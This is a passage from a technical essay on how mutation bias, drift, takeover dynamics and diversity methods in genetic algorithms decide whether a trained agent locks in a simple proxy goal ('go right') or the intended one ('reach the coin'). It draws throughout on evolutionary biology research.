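Raising T's fitness hardly improves its odds, because no mutant can have more than a 100% chance of taking over, which is 21 times P's chance. By the same calculation, P would still win at about 48 to 1 even if T's fitness were unlimited. If the coin is always at the right-hand end and the two goals have equal fitness, P wins at 1,000 to 1, as in Guess and Check. The odds are also 1,000 to 1 for hill climbing with a single network under the strict rule, because that rule accepts any improvement, whatever its size.

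The figure of 524 to 1 is based on instantaneous takeover. With these numbers, P needs about 200 generations to spread through the population, and a T mutant that appears during that time can still overtake it. Allowing roughly for this lowers the odds to about 300 to 1.

### Mutation bias in biology

Biologists long doubted that a bias in mutation could steer evolution in this way. Mutation rates are tiny compared with the fitness differences that selection acts on, so selection seemed able to overcome any bias easily. Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001), in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*, showed that this argument assumes the competing variants are already present. In that case, repeated mutation can only slightly change their frequencies. If the variants still have to arise, a mutation bias affects which one selection gets to act on first.

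Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, ran the same model again under many conditions. Each population started without either of two beneficial mutations and could evolve toward one or the other. One mutation gave an advantage of 2%, while the other gave 1% but arose up to 1,000 times as often. Stoltzfus simulated populations of between 100 and a million, hundreds of times for each setting. In populations of 100 or 1,000, the odds in favor of the more frequent mutation were approximately B/K, where B is the ratio of the mutation rates and K is the ratio of the advantages. With B = 1,000 and K = 2, the odds are 500 to 1, almost the same as in the example with P and T.

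Stronger selection did not reduce the effect. The odds barely changed when Stoltzfus varied the larger advantage from 0.1% to 20% and kept the ratio between the two advantages the same. Lower mutation rates didn't weaken the effect either, and brought the odds closer to B/K. But when each variant made up just 0.5% of the starting population, mutation bias had essentially no effect, because the two then competed directly under selection.

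Stoltzfus compares these two situations to a sushi conveyor and a buffet. If five salmon dishes pass on the conveyor for every tuna dish, a customer who prefers tuna may still eat mostly salmon, because each decision is only whether to take the passing dish. At a buffet, the same customer takes the tuna.

Real searches can fall between the two. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag et al., 2023) reviews simulations of evolving proteins that measured the influence of mutation bias on a scale from 0 to 1. The influence was close to 1 when the population produced about one new mutation every 10,000 generations. It eventually fell to 0 as mutations became more frequent, with most of the drop between one mutation every 100 generations and one every generation.

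In a genetic algorithm, nearly every copy carries some noise, so the relevant rate is how often a mutation produces one of the competing goals. In the example, T appears once in 10,000 generations, so for T the search is clearly like the conveyor belt. With a population of ten million instead of 1,000, T would appear about once a generation. It would then nearly always be present before P could finish taking over, and it would usually win because of its higher fitness.

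### The arrival of the frequent

Biologists have measured how much more often some variants appear than others in systems small enough to enumerate. Their usual test case is RNA, a molecule built from a chain of four kinds of unit that folds into a shape. Mutation changes the sequence of units, called the genotype, and selection acts on the folded shape, called the phenotype. Many sequences fold into the same shape, and some shapes have far more sequences than others. In a neural network, the parameters correspond to the genotype and the behavior to the phenotype.

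Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, worked out how long a population takes to discover a given shape. In the simplest case, the median time is

ln 2 / (N × m),

where m is the chance that a copy mutates into that shape. For P and T in a population of 1,000, this gives about 7 generations and 6,900 generations. Discovery comes well before takeover, since most of the mutants that first discover a goal die out.

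Schaper and Louis then checked the theory against RNA sequences 20 units long. The roughly 1.1 trillion such sequences fold into only 11,219 shapes. A simulated population started with one common shape and searched for the others by mutation. It found the most frequent shapes, those with the most sequences, in about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, it had still missed over 42% of the shapes one mutation away from some sequence with the starting shape. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding all of them would take more than 10 trillion generations. The difference in frequency between shapes grows with the length of the molecule. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that the most frequent shape has about 10 orders of magnitude more sequences than the rarest at length 20, and over 50 orders of magnitude more at length 100.

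Schaper and Louis also simulated competition between a common shape and a rare one, using sequences of length 12. From the starting shape, 6.7% of mutations led to the common shape and 0.15% to the rare one, a ratio of about 45. No single mutation turned either of these shapes into the other. In a population of 1,000, they gave the common shape a fitness advantage of 0.2% and the rare shape an equal or larger one, then ran each simulation until one of the two had taken over. The common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was much fitter. They call this effect "the arrival of the frequent".

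When mutations are rare, the whole population shares one sequence for long periods, and mutation keeps producing the same few neighboring sequences. If one of these has the common shape, that shape appears many times in quick succession and gets several chances to spread before any other new shape appears. The formula for P and T uses average rates and ignores this clustering, so it can understate the advantage of a common goal.

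This comparison deliberately used a small ratio, 45, so the population found the rare shape fairly regularly once the mutation rate was high enough. If the ratio were a billion, no practical increase in the mutation rate would make that happen.

### Simple shapes in evolution

Frequent goals are simple goals only if simplicity makes them frequent. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* with polyominoes, flat shapes made of square tiles. Each genome in their simulation is a string of bits describing up to 16 kinds of tile and which edges stick together. The computer places one tile, then adds others at random wherever they fit until no more will stick. It repeats the assembly 20 times, and a genome that gives inconsistent or endlessly growing shapes gets zero fitness.

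Johnston and colleagues evolved populations of 100 genomes, with an average of 0.1 mutations per genome per generation, and selected for shapes with exactly 16 tiles. All 13,079,255 such shapes had the same fitness. The 17 most symmetric ones make up just over a millionth of the possibilities, but they accounted for about 30% of the shapes that took over.

Symmetric shapes need fewer instructions because they reuse the same tiles and edges, so they have more volume, as simple functions do in many neural networks. Johnston and colleagues also drew 100 million genomes at random, and each shape's frequency in this sample closely predicted how often it took over in the evolving populations. Among equally fit shapes, mutation and selection therefore produced much the same results as Guess and Check would have. The relation between simplicity and frequency was similar when they gave each shape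 a random fitness.

The same pattern appears in nature. RNA of length 30 has about three million possible shapes, but a database of natural molecules contained only 17,603 of them. How often a shape appeared in the database correlated with how often it appeared among random sequences (correlation 0.71). For molecules of length 100, grouped by their broad outline, the correlation was 0.92. Simple and symmetric arrangements were also far more common among more than 34,000 protein complexes than they are among all possible arrangements.

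The evidence from nature is less conclusive than the simulations. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) points out that the best solution to a problem is often simple because the physical constraints behind it are simple. A symmetric protein might therefore be common because it works best, not because it arises most often. The polyomino simulation rules out this explanation by giving all 16-tile shapes the same fitness, but the evidence from nature has no such control.

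Johnston and colleagues also studied a model of the cell cycle in yeast. When they varied the model's 156 parameters, the natural behavior was both the simplest and the most frequent they found. But they varied each parameter around its natural value, which may have favored the natural behavior.

Johnston and colleagues also expect the bias to be weak for traits that many genes influence slightly, such as those breeders can shift in any direction. Some goals may be more like these traits than like polyominoes. If an agent can come to care about coins gradually, and each step improves its score, then selection doesn't need a rare mutation that produces T all at once.

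### Simple from where the search stands

So far, simplicity has meant the length of a complete description. But a mutation edits an existing system, so the relevant measure is how much of that system has to change.

Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, study a bound on the chance that a mutation turns one phenotype, x, into another, y. Dingle had derived it with others in earlier work on RNA and protein structures. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

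P(x → y) ≤ 2^(−aK(y|x)).

This has the same form as the simplicity bound for random draws, except that K(y|x) is the *conditional* complexity of y, which is how much extra information it takes to produce y from x. Dingle and colleagues estimate it by compressing x and y together and subtracting the compressed size of x alone. Conditional complexity is low if y is simple, but also if y is complicated and closely resembles x.

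For example, if you start with the string abb, producing abbabbabb takes very little extra information, because it is just three copies of abb. If you start with baa, the easy string to produce is baabaabaa. The two longer strings are equally simple overall, so which one is the simpler next step depends on the starting string.

The same can happen with goals, even when one goal is simpler overall. In the rough model of the previous section, each required weight cuts the odds by a factor of ten. An agent with no useful machinery needs four weights for "go right" and seven for "reach the coin".

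Now suppose an agent has already been trained to collect yellow gems. It has a detector for small yellow objects and a circuit that steers toward whatever the detector finds. Extending the detector to coins might require the right changes to only two weights, so one mutation in 100 would produce T. "Go right" still needs four, because the gem training doesn't help with it. T is now 100 times as likely to appear as P, and it is also fitter. The game, scoring and mutations are the same for both agents, but the simplest next goal is "reach the coin" for this agent and "go right" for the other.

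Training can therefore favor simplicity at every step and still be strongly path dependent over a whole run. Each goal that takes over changes which goals are close by, so an early accident can alter what is simple later. Fuqua and Vakirlis (2026), in *Emergence Biases in Molecular Evolution*, use "emergence bias" for the corresponding effect in DNA, where an existing sequence makes some new functions more likely than others to arise by mutation.

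Schaper and Louis's RNA data include a clear case where the starting point matters more than volume. Of the 11,219 shapes, 2,580 could not be reached by a single mutation from any sequence in the connected set where the population started, although some of them were quite common overall. Guess and Check would easily find these common shapes. A search by small mutations would have to pass through another shape first, and under strict selection that shape would need to be at least as fit as the current one.

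The size of the mutations determines whether the search favors goals that are simple overall or goals that are simple given the current one. Dingle and colleagues note that the conditional bound holds only for one or a few mutations, because many at once amount to drawing a new genotype at random. The same should be true of the noise in a genetic algorithm. With very small noise, the search mostly finds goals near the current one. Noise large enough to scramble the whole network would bring back the preference for goals that are simple overall, but it would also destroy whatever the network had learned.

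How well does conditional complexity predict real mutations? Dingle and colleagues tried it on five simulated systems:

- a model of the daily biological clock
- a gene regulation network
- the development of seals' teeth
- polyominoes
- simplified protein folding.

Transitions with low conditional complexity tended to be more likely in all five systems except perhaps the proteins, but few of the systems met all three of Dingle and colleagues' increasingly strict standards for prediction. This bound, like the one for random draws, is only an upper limit. It applies to discrete patterns that a genotype produces reliably, such as a shape or a sequence. None of the systems was a neural network, and measuring the distance between two goals like this would first require a way to write them down as patterns.

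### Rerunning the search

When a goal turns up early in a training run, it may be because mutations produce that goal very often, or because of luck. A single run isn't enough to tell which. In the worked example, T wins the first takeover in about one run in 500, and someone who saw only such a run might well conclude that this kind of training naturally produces agents that seek coins.

Rerunning the search with different random seeds shows whether a goal came early because it is common or by accident. A common goal will come early again. If P wins each first takeover at odds of about 500 to 1, it has a 96% chance of winning 20 reruns in a row. A goal that came early by accident will usually be replaced by another. If 50 workable goals are equally likely to come first, a second run has only a 1 in 50 chance of matching the first.

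In general, if goal i comes first with probability p_i, two runs agree with probability

Σ p_i² = 1/n + n × Var(p),

where n is the number of possible goals and Var(p) is the variance of their probabilities. As Cano and colleagues explain for evolution, repeatability falls with the number of possibilities and rises with how unequal their chances are.

Cano and colleagues review experiments in which biologists ran this test on living populations. In one experiment, 20 populations of a virus adapted separately to the same conditions. The most frequent mutation arose in six of them, although it was only the fourth most beneficial. That is far more agreement than chance alone would produce, but far less than in the example with P and T.

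Recurrence shows that a result is not an accident, but not that mutation is responsible, because the fittest result could also recur. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring fitness and mutation rate separately. Researchers did this in another experiment, with 284 cultures of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that had become resistant to an antibiotic. They found 35 different resistance mutations in one gene and measured the mutation rates for 11 of them. These rates varied 30-fold, while the estimated chances of spreading varied less than twofold. How often a mutation took over was roughly proportional to its mutation rate, and the most frequent one was not the fittest.

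The most convincing experiment changed the mutation rate directly. Two strains of a related bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, had lost the ability to move and evolved it again. One strain recovered through the same mutation over 95% of the time, while the other recovered through mutations in a variety of genes. The researchers traced this difference to a mutation hotspot, a stretch of DNA that mutates unusually often. They removed the hotspot from the first strain and built it into the second, changing the DNA without changing the resulting protein. The first strain then recovered through a variety of mutations, and the second mostly through a single one.

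Something similar is possible with neural networks. Doubling a ReLU unit's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's behavior. But it does change the effect of random noise of a fixed size, and so which behaviors a mutation is likely to produce. If many such changes altered which goal recurs, the cause would have to be mutation rather than fitness, because the starting fitness and the scoring of every goal would be the same.

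The reruns should include several unrelated starting networks. If they all start from the same network and differ only in their mutations, a goal may recur just because it is close to that network, as "reach the coin" is for the agent that collects gems. A goal that recurs from one start but not from others is simple given that start. If it recurs from all of them, and measurements show that it isn't fitter than its rivals, it is probably common in the parameter space as a whole.

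## How one goal takes over a population

When a population contains several goals, their shares change each generation, and usually only one is left in the end. The simplest model of this process leaves out chance and mutation, and its equation has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence.

### Selection as Bayesian updating

Imagine a population so large that luck averages out, with no mutation. Let x_i be the share of networks with goal i, f_i the fitness of those networks, and f̄ the average fitness of the population. In the next generation, the share is

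x_i′ = x_i f_i / f̄.

This is the replicator equation. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H_i after some evidence E:

P(H_i | E) = P(H_i) P(E | H_i) / P(E).

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, independently pointed out that the replicator equation has the same form as Bayes' rule. A goal's current share of the population corresponds to the prior probability of a hypothesis, its fitness to the likelihood (how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence), and its new share to the posterior probability.

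Suppose 89% of the networks in the CoinRun-like example have neither goal, 10% have "go right" (P) and 1% have "reach the coin" (T). The average fitness is 0.89 × 1.00 + 0.10 × 1.05 + 0.01 × 1.10 = 1.006. After one generation, P's share rises from 10% to 0.10 × 1.05 / 1.006, or 10.4%. One update changes the shares very little, but the same multiplication happens in every generation.

| Generation | Neither | P | T |
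|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 35.7% | 36.6% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 8.7% | 90.8% |
| 200 | almost none | 0.1% | 99.9% |

P spreads at first, because it is fitter than average. Once T has raised the average above 1.05, P declines.

After any number of generations, a goal's share is its initial share multiplied by its relative fitness in each generation. If some levels suit P and others suit T, the order of the levels doesn't change the result, and history matters only through the initial mix of goals.

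If the population starts as random networks, the initial mix reflects the volume of each goal. Goals with equal fitness keep their original proportions forever, so the result matches Guess and Check. If T is fitter, it gains about 4.8% on P in every generation and makes up a 1,000-fold disadvantage in about 150 generations. In terms of description length, T starts ten bits behind and gains about 0.07 bits per generation. In this model, a simplicity prior can therefore delay the fitter goal but not stop it.

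The correspondence between selection and Bayes' rule has limits. Harper notes that Bayes' rule is a special case of the replicator equation, because a variant's fitness may depend on the rest of the population, as when agents play against each other. In *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, Iacovacci (2026) stresses that the analogy holds only for pure selection in an infinite population. Mutation can introduce a goal that no network had at the start, whereas Bayes' rule keeps a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero at zero. According to Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, selection with mutation corresponds to prediction in a hidden Markov model, in which the truth may change between observations.

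### Drift in a finite population

In a population of 1,000, the mix in the table contains ten networks with T. Under the replicator equation, T is certain to win. In the Moran process from the previous section, however, all ten lines would die out 39% of the time even if the other 990 networks had only baseline fitness, and 63% of the time if those 990 all had P. This is drift, or change caused by chance, and it is most likely to eliminate rare goals. A single T network among baseline networks usually leaves no lasting descendants, but with 50 T networks, the chance that all their lines die out is below 1%.

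A population that starts as 1,000 random networks has a more basic problem, because it usually contains no T for selection to favor.

Drift can also move a population between equally good solutions. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a toy problem with two alternating tasks and a small plateau of settings that solved both equally well. The genetic algorithm found the plateau, but the population was still there at the end of only 1 of 24 runs. It drifted randomly across the plateau until a change of task pulled it off one side. With much smaller mutations, it stayed on the plateau in 21 of 24 runs.

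The amount of drift depends on how the algorithm chooses parents. In the Moran process, fitter networks are only somewhat more likely to reproduce. Such and colleagues' algorithm allows only the top scorers to reproduce and always keeps the best network. If scores are exact, it can't lose the fittest goal by bad luck. It still can if scores are noisy, because a network with T may score badly in a few games and not be selected.

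### How long a takeover takes

When only P and the baseline compete, the ratio of P networks to baseline networks grows by 5% per generation. To go from one network in 1,000 to all but one, it has to rise from 1/999 to 999. A general approximation for the number of generations is

(2/s) ln N,

where s is the fitness advantage and N is the population size. For P, this gives about 280 generations.

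That is an overestimate for a mutation that starts in one network, because a lineage that survives drift has usually had a lucky start. For strong selection in a large population, *The fixation time of a strongly beneficial allele in a structured population* (Greven, Pfaffelhuber and colleagues, 2014) gives a formula equivalent to (2/s) ln(Ns), or about 160 generations for P. With these numbers, the Moran process takes an average of around 180 generations.

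*From Cells to Islands* (2008) defines takeover time as the number of generations it takes for copies of the best individual to fill the population when selection is the only operation. Researchers often use it to measure the strength of selection, which affects takeover time much more than population size does. Doubling the population adds only about 28 generations for P.

In a genetic algorithm, a new goal can take over a population in two generations. Suppose the top 20 of 1,000 networks become parents, and one network has a new goal that outscores all the others. As one of 20 parents, it has about 50 offspring. If the scores are exact and mutation leaves the goal intact, the next 20 parents all come from these offspring, so every network in the following generation has the new goal.

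An advantage of 0.1% would have the same result as one of 5%, because only rank matters. The odds that P comes first would therefore be 1,000 to 1, as in strict hill climbing.

### Premature convergence

A fast takeover is useful if the winner is the best solution the search could have found. Otherwise, it can cause premature convergence. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) describes this as a population collapsing into identical or very similar members before it has explored properly. The algorithm may then behave like hill climbing, but with the extra work of maintaining a population.

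Sudholt reviews proofs of this for a test problem called TwoMax. Each candidate is a string of n bits, and its fitness is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. The two best strings are therefore all ones and all zeros. The algorithm repeatedly copies a random member of the population, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the worst member with the copy if the copy is at least as good.

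If the population is small compared with the number of bits, n, the first of the two best strings to appear usually fills the population with copies of itself before the other appears. Switching to the other then requires flipping every bit in a single mutation, which has probability n^(−n). For 30 bits, that is about 1 in 2 × 10⁴⁴.

The two strings are equally fit and equally simple, so neither fitness nor simplicity can predict which one a run will end with. The result is a clear case of lock-in, which is, in Hebbar and Hubinger's terms, consistent over time but inconsistent between runs.

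A second problem in Sudholt's survey, LOLZ, is closer to the choice between a proxy and an intended goal. A string earns points for the number of leading ones or leading zeros, but the points for zeros stop at a cap. Early in the search, the two strategies score equally well. Drift leads the whole population to one of them, and each further bit makes switching harder. About half the time, the population settles on zeros and gets stuck at the cap. The same choice recurs in later blocks of the string. With ten blocks, only about one run in 1,000 would settle on ones in every block.

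Stronger selection raises the risk of premature convergence because it shortens takeover and leaves less time for alternatives to appear. *From Cells to Islands* therefore recommends weaker selection for problems with several local optima. One way to weaken selection is to place the candidates on a grid and let each compete only with its neighbors. *Anisotropic selection in cellular genetic algorithms* (2008) notes that this lengthens takeover compared with a fully mixed population of the same size.

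A larger population produces more mutants in each generation, while takeover takes only slightly longer, so more alternatives can appear before it is complete.

Mutation restores variety that selection has removed. *Evolutionary Landscape and Management of Population Diversity* (2015) reports a result by Leung and colleagues for a genetic algorithm without mutation. If the bit strings in a population still differ at δ positions, the algorithm can search only 2^δ strings. For example, if 20-bit strings all agree at 15 positions, it can reach only 32 of about a million possible strings.

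Very small mutations can also leave a population with little variety. For one control problem, Nisioti and colleagues used a rule that shrinks mutations whenever a network with the population's average weights performs much worse than the population's best members. In all forty runs, the mutation size stayed at its minimum for the second half of training, and the population became near-copies of one network. Large mutations avoid this but are more likely to break networks that work.

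Recombination can join useful parts of two parent networks, but only if the parents differ. Sudholt points out that crossing two very similar parents achieves little that mutation could not. Very different parents may not combine well either. When Nisioti and colleagues averaged the weights of networks that solved different tasks, the result solved none of them. Averaging is cruder than the crossover most genetic algorithms use, but both depend on parts of one network still working alongside parts of another.

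### Competition between overlapping takeovers

A T mutant that appears while P is still spreading can overtake it. Biologists call this clonal interference. According to *Clonal Interference, Multiple Mutations, and Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations* (2008), the effect is strongest in populations without recombination.

A new T mutant's chance of surviving drift depends on its fitness relative to the current average. That chance falls from about 9% while P is rare to about 4.5% once nearly every network has P. *Fluctuation theorems and exact multi-allele fixation probabilities* (2026) confirms with exact calculations that a new mutant's chance falls as its established rivals become fitter. Its chance is lower even when the rivals' advantages and disadvantages cancel out on average, because some of them are still fitter than average.

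Campos, Adami and Wilke found in *Modeling Stochastic Clonal Interference* that the time between two mutants' appearances does not change the chance that at least one of them succeeds, only which one takes over. The chance that at least one succeeds is the same as for a single mutant carrying both improvements. For one P mutant and one T mutant, the combined fitness is 1.05 × 1.10 = 1.155, which gives a 13.4% chance that one of the two takes over.

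Takeovers happen one at a time if beneficial mutations are rare enough. *Beneficial mutation-selection balance and the effect of linkage on positive selection* gives the condition as far fewer than 1/ln(Ns) such mutations per generation. For T in a population of 1,000, this threshold is about 0.2. T appears only 0.0001 times per generation, so it will rarely interrupt P's takeover.

With a million networks, T appears once every ten generations. P appears 100 times per generation, so it spreads from many networks at once and reaches half the population after about 125 generations. By then, about 12 T mutants have appeared, and on average about one survives drift. P would still typically make up most of the population for a hundred generations or more before T overtook it, and someone who inspected the run during that time could easily conclude that P had won.

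Clonal interference favors mutations with large advantages. *The Speed of Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations* reports that as populations grow, the mutations that take over bring larger benefits, but each further increase in size speeds up adaptation by less. In large populations, a mutation's success therefore depends more on its fitness and less on whether it was found first.

However, selection acts on the fitness of the whole network, which depends only partly on its goal. Greven and colleagues describe genetic hitchhiking, in which neutral variants spread because they sit close to a beneficial one on the same DNA. In a genetic algorithm without crossover, a network inherits all its features together, so any of them can hitchhike. Suppose a P network learns to jump better and its fitness rises by 8%, to 1.134. Its fitness is now higher than an ordinary T network's 1.10, so P can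 take over even though T is the better goal for agents with equal skills.

### Methods that keep alternatives alive

Fitness sharing reduces the fitness of networks that resemble many others. Sudholt gives the usual formula, in which the shared fitness of network x is

f(x) / Σ sh(x, y).

The sum runs over all members y of the population, including x. The similarity sh(x, y) is 1 for identical networks and falls to 0 beyond a chosen distance. Suppose it is 1 for two networks with the same goal and 0 for two with different goals. A population of 1,000 divided between P and T would then settle at about 488 networks with P and 512 with T, because the two goals have equal shared fitness at those numbers.

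The algorithm can't measure goals directly, so it has to measure distance by something else. If it compares actions on ordinary training levels, P and T look almost identical, and sharing does nothing to protect P from T. Comparing weights can make two networks with the same goal look very different. Sudholt's survey includes a similar failure on TwoMax, where rejecting exact duplicates lets the population fill up with slight variants of the first best string found. Fitness sharing does find both best strings, in any population of three or more, when it measures distance by the number of ones, which happens to separate the two solutions perfectly.

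In deterministic crowding, each offspring competes only with its own parent, so the method needs no distance measure and the population becomes a set of independent lineages. On TwoMax, ten lineages reach both best strings at least 99.8% of the time. The method can preserve different goals even if they lead to the same behavior in training, but only if some lineage finds each goal. In the worked example, a lineage finds T before P about once in 1,001 attempts, so a population would need nearly 700 lineages for a 50% chance that at least one does.

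Island models divide the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. They too can preserve goals that look alike, but only temporarily if migration continues. Greven and colleagues' results imply that, with strong selection and around one migrant per generation, a takeover starting at one end of a row of four islands takes about 2.5 times as long as in a mixed population.

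On LOLZ, that delay can be enough for islands with suitable migration to solve the problem efficiently, whereas a single large population and completely isolated islands both need time that grows exponentially with problem size. The islands that choose ones keep improving after the others reach the cap, and their migrants then take over the stuck islands. An island model could help T in the same way if T's advantage over P appears only late in training.

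Novelty search preserves a variety of behaviors. *Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2025) describes it as dropping the original objective and rewarding solutions only for being different from earlier ones. Quality-diversity methods combine novelty with competition between similar solutions. MAP-Elites, one of the best known, divides a space of chosen behavioral features into cells and keeps the highest-scoring network in each cell.

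If the features were how often an agent jumps and where it finishes, MAP-Elites could fill its cells with agents that run right in different styles but have the same goal. P and T would usually finish in the same place, so they could share a cell, and the higher-scoring T would then replace P. Measuring the features on levels where the coin has moved would put P and T in different cells and preserve both. But the designer would already have to suspect that agents might learn to go right instead of seeking the coin.

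### Novelty in a changing task

Nisioti and colleagues measured how much diversity a genetic algorithm keeps with and without a reward for novelty. They trained networks on a series of 20 control tasks, changing the task every 200 generations, for example by reversing the order of the actions. When novelty was rewarded, a weak network could survive if no fitter network behaved like it. To measure diversity, they gave pairs of networks the same 512 situations and counted how often their actions differed.

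In the ordinary genetic algorithm, diversity fell during the first task and stayed low. In the classic control problems, two networks disagreed in 8% to 23% of situations, compared to 25% to 44% with novelty. In a separate analysis of two of these problems in the same paper, the ranges overlapped, at 14% to 39% for the ordinary algorithm and 33% to 45% with novelty.

The benefit was clearest in DeepSea, a game in which only one path leads to the reward. Each new task changed which actions followed that path. The version with novelty found the path again after 57% of the changes, compared with 11% for the ordinary version. Disagreement alone did not produce this result, because a population trained by gradient descent disagreed more often but its best member earned less than half as much reward. That population disagreed in 42% of situations, compared with 25% for the version with novelty.

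The experiment also shows why distance between weights is a poor measure of diversity. In two of the control problems, the ordinary genetic algorithm's networks had weights around 30 times as far apart as those of an evolution strategy's copies, yet the networks still chose the same action in most situations. Some weights had grown 10 to 100 times larger, which can happen in a ReLU network without changing its behavior.

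The networks acted in more varied ways, but there is no evidence that they had different goals. In MountainCar, one of the problems, the controls and observations changed but the car always had to reach the same flag.

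## Whether a later goal replaces the first

After "go right" (P) has taken over a population, "reach the coin" (T) can replace it only if a T mutant appears and spreads. If this usually takes longer than the training run, most runs will end with P still dominant, even though T is fitter.

### Waiting for a better goal

Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, give the rate at which one variant replaces another as

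N × μ × φ(r),

where N is the size of the population, μ is the chance that a copy mutates into the new variant, and φ(r) is the chance that a single mutant with relative fitness r takes over. For T in a population of P networks, φ is about 4.5%. With 1,000 networks and a 1 in 10 million chance of T at each birth, a T mutant that goes on to take over appears once in 220,000 generations on average. Spreading then takes only a few hundred generations, so almost all of the delay is the wait for the right mutant.

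These mutants appear at random but at a constant rate. The chance that one has appeared within t generations is therefore 1 − e^(−t/220,000).

| Generations after P takes over | Chance that T has replaced P |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 220,000 | 63% |
| 1 million | 99% |

A run that starts with T, by contrast, almost never switches to P. P mutants appear every ten generations, but each has a chance of only about 3 in 10²² of taking over. After 10,000 generations, nearly all runs still have the goal they started with, whether P or T, so an experimenter who compared the two groups would find strong path dependence. After a million generations, almost all runs in both groups have T, so the experimenter would find hardly any.

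The wait is inversely proportional to μ. If the P networks already have a coin detector and 1 mutation in 10,000 connects it to the agent's steering, the average wait falls from 220,000 generations to 220.

The wait also depends on how the algorithm selects parents. If only the top 20 networks reproduce and the scores are exact, every T mutant takes over, and the average wait falls to 10,000 generations.

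### When the intermediate step scores worse

So far, a single mutation has been enough to turn P into T. But an agent might have to lose its habit of running right before it can learn to follow a coin detector, and it would do neither well in between. Biologists call this a fitness valley. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* models a valley with two mutations, where the first lowers fitness and the second raises it above the starting level.

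Suppose that T takes two mutations from P. Each has a chance of 1 in 10,000, and they can't occur in the same copy. For a population of 1,000 in the Moran process, the wait depends on how well the intermediate networks score:

| Fitness of the intermediate | Approximate average wait for T |
|---|---|
| 1.075 (between P and T) | 900 generations |
| 1.05 (same as P) | 4,500 generations |
| 1.00 (same as neither goal) | 110,000 generations |
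| 0.525 (half of P) | 2.2 million generations |

In the third row, the intermediate has practically no chance of taking over a population of 1,000. But before its lineage dies out, it leaves about 20 copies on average, and any of these might mutate into T. The chance that one does and then takes over is 20 × 1/10,000 × 4.5%, or about 1 in 11,000. An intermediate appears every ten generations, which gives the wait of 110,000 generations. Biologists call this route stochastic tunneling, because the population gets from P to T without ever consisting entirely of intermediates.

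Wider valleys take much longer to cross. If T required one more step at a fitness of 1.00, the wait would be 500 times as long, or about 55 million generations.

*The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* explains that tunneling becomes the main route only in populations above a certain size. In this example, that size is about 130 networks. Smaller populations can drift into the valley as a whole. With 50 networks, an intermediate takes over about once in 42,000 generations, and the population can then go on to T or back to P. A small population can therefore escape an early goal sooner than a large one, even though it produces fewer mutants.

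An intermediate can be slightly fitter than P and still behave like the neutral one in the second row. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* notes that the results for neutral intermediates also hold for weakly beneficial ones. Drift still dominates if the advantage is small enough.

Strict selection prevents both tunneling and drifting. With top-20 selection and exact scores, an intermediate that scores worse than P leaves no offspring, so the population, like a strict hill climber, cannot leave P through a valley. Strict selection makes replacement much faster when T is one mutation away, but impossible when every route to T passes through a valley.

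Luck can help an intermediate survive. In the model from *Fitness variation in isogenic populations*, groups of relatives differ in fitness for reasons other than their genes, and a daughter's fitness depends partly on her mother's luck. This variation helps populations cross fitness valleys. Noisy game scores could also help, but probably less, because each network plays its own games and does not inherit its parent's lucky score.

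### The long-run balance between volume and fitness

If a population can move in both directions between P and T, its starting point eventually stops mattering. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* describes this for the Moran process with rare mutations, where the share of time spent at each genotype approaches the same fixed distribution whatever the initial genotype.

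Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, worked out this distribution. In the long run, the population must switch from P to T as often as it switches back. The time spent at P, multiplied by the rate of switching to T, therefore equals the time spent at T multiplied by the rate of switching to P. The ratio of the two takeover probabilities in the Moran process simplifies to

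φ(r) / φ(1/r) = r^(N−1).

Mutation without selection would divide the time according to volume. With selection, the result is

(time at T) / (time at P) = (V_T / V_P) × (f_T / f_P)^(N−1),

where V is volume and f is fitness. Manhart and colleagues confirm the exponent of N − 1 and show that the relation between takeover probabilities must be a power law in any model whose steady state looks the same forward and backward in time.

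The formula applies to individual parameter settings, but we can add up all the settings that share a goal. *Evolution of new regulatory functions on biophysically realistic fitness landscapes* does something similar for gene regulation, sorting every genotype into one of a few broad outcomes.

P has 1,000 times the volume of T, while T is 1.048 times as fit. The long-run odds depend on the size of the population:

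| Networks | Long-run odds between P and T |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10 to 1 for P |
| 150 | about even |
| 200 | 10 to 1 for T |
| 1,000 | more than 10¹⁷ to 1 for T |

P's greater simplicity gives it an advantage of about ten bits of description length. Each additional network in the population gives T about 0.07 bits, so the two advantages balance at roughly 150 networks. In physics, the same kind of formula describes how much time particles spend in a few low-energy states and in many high-energy ones. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* explains that a larger population corresponds to a lower temperature, which makes small differences in fitness matter more.

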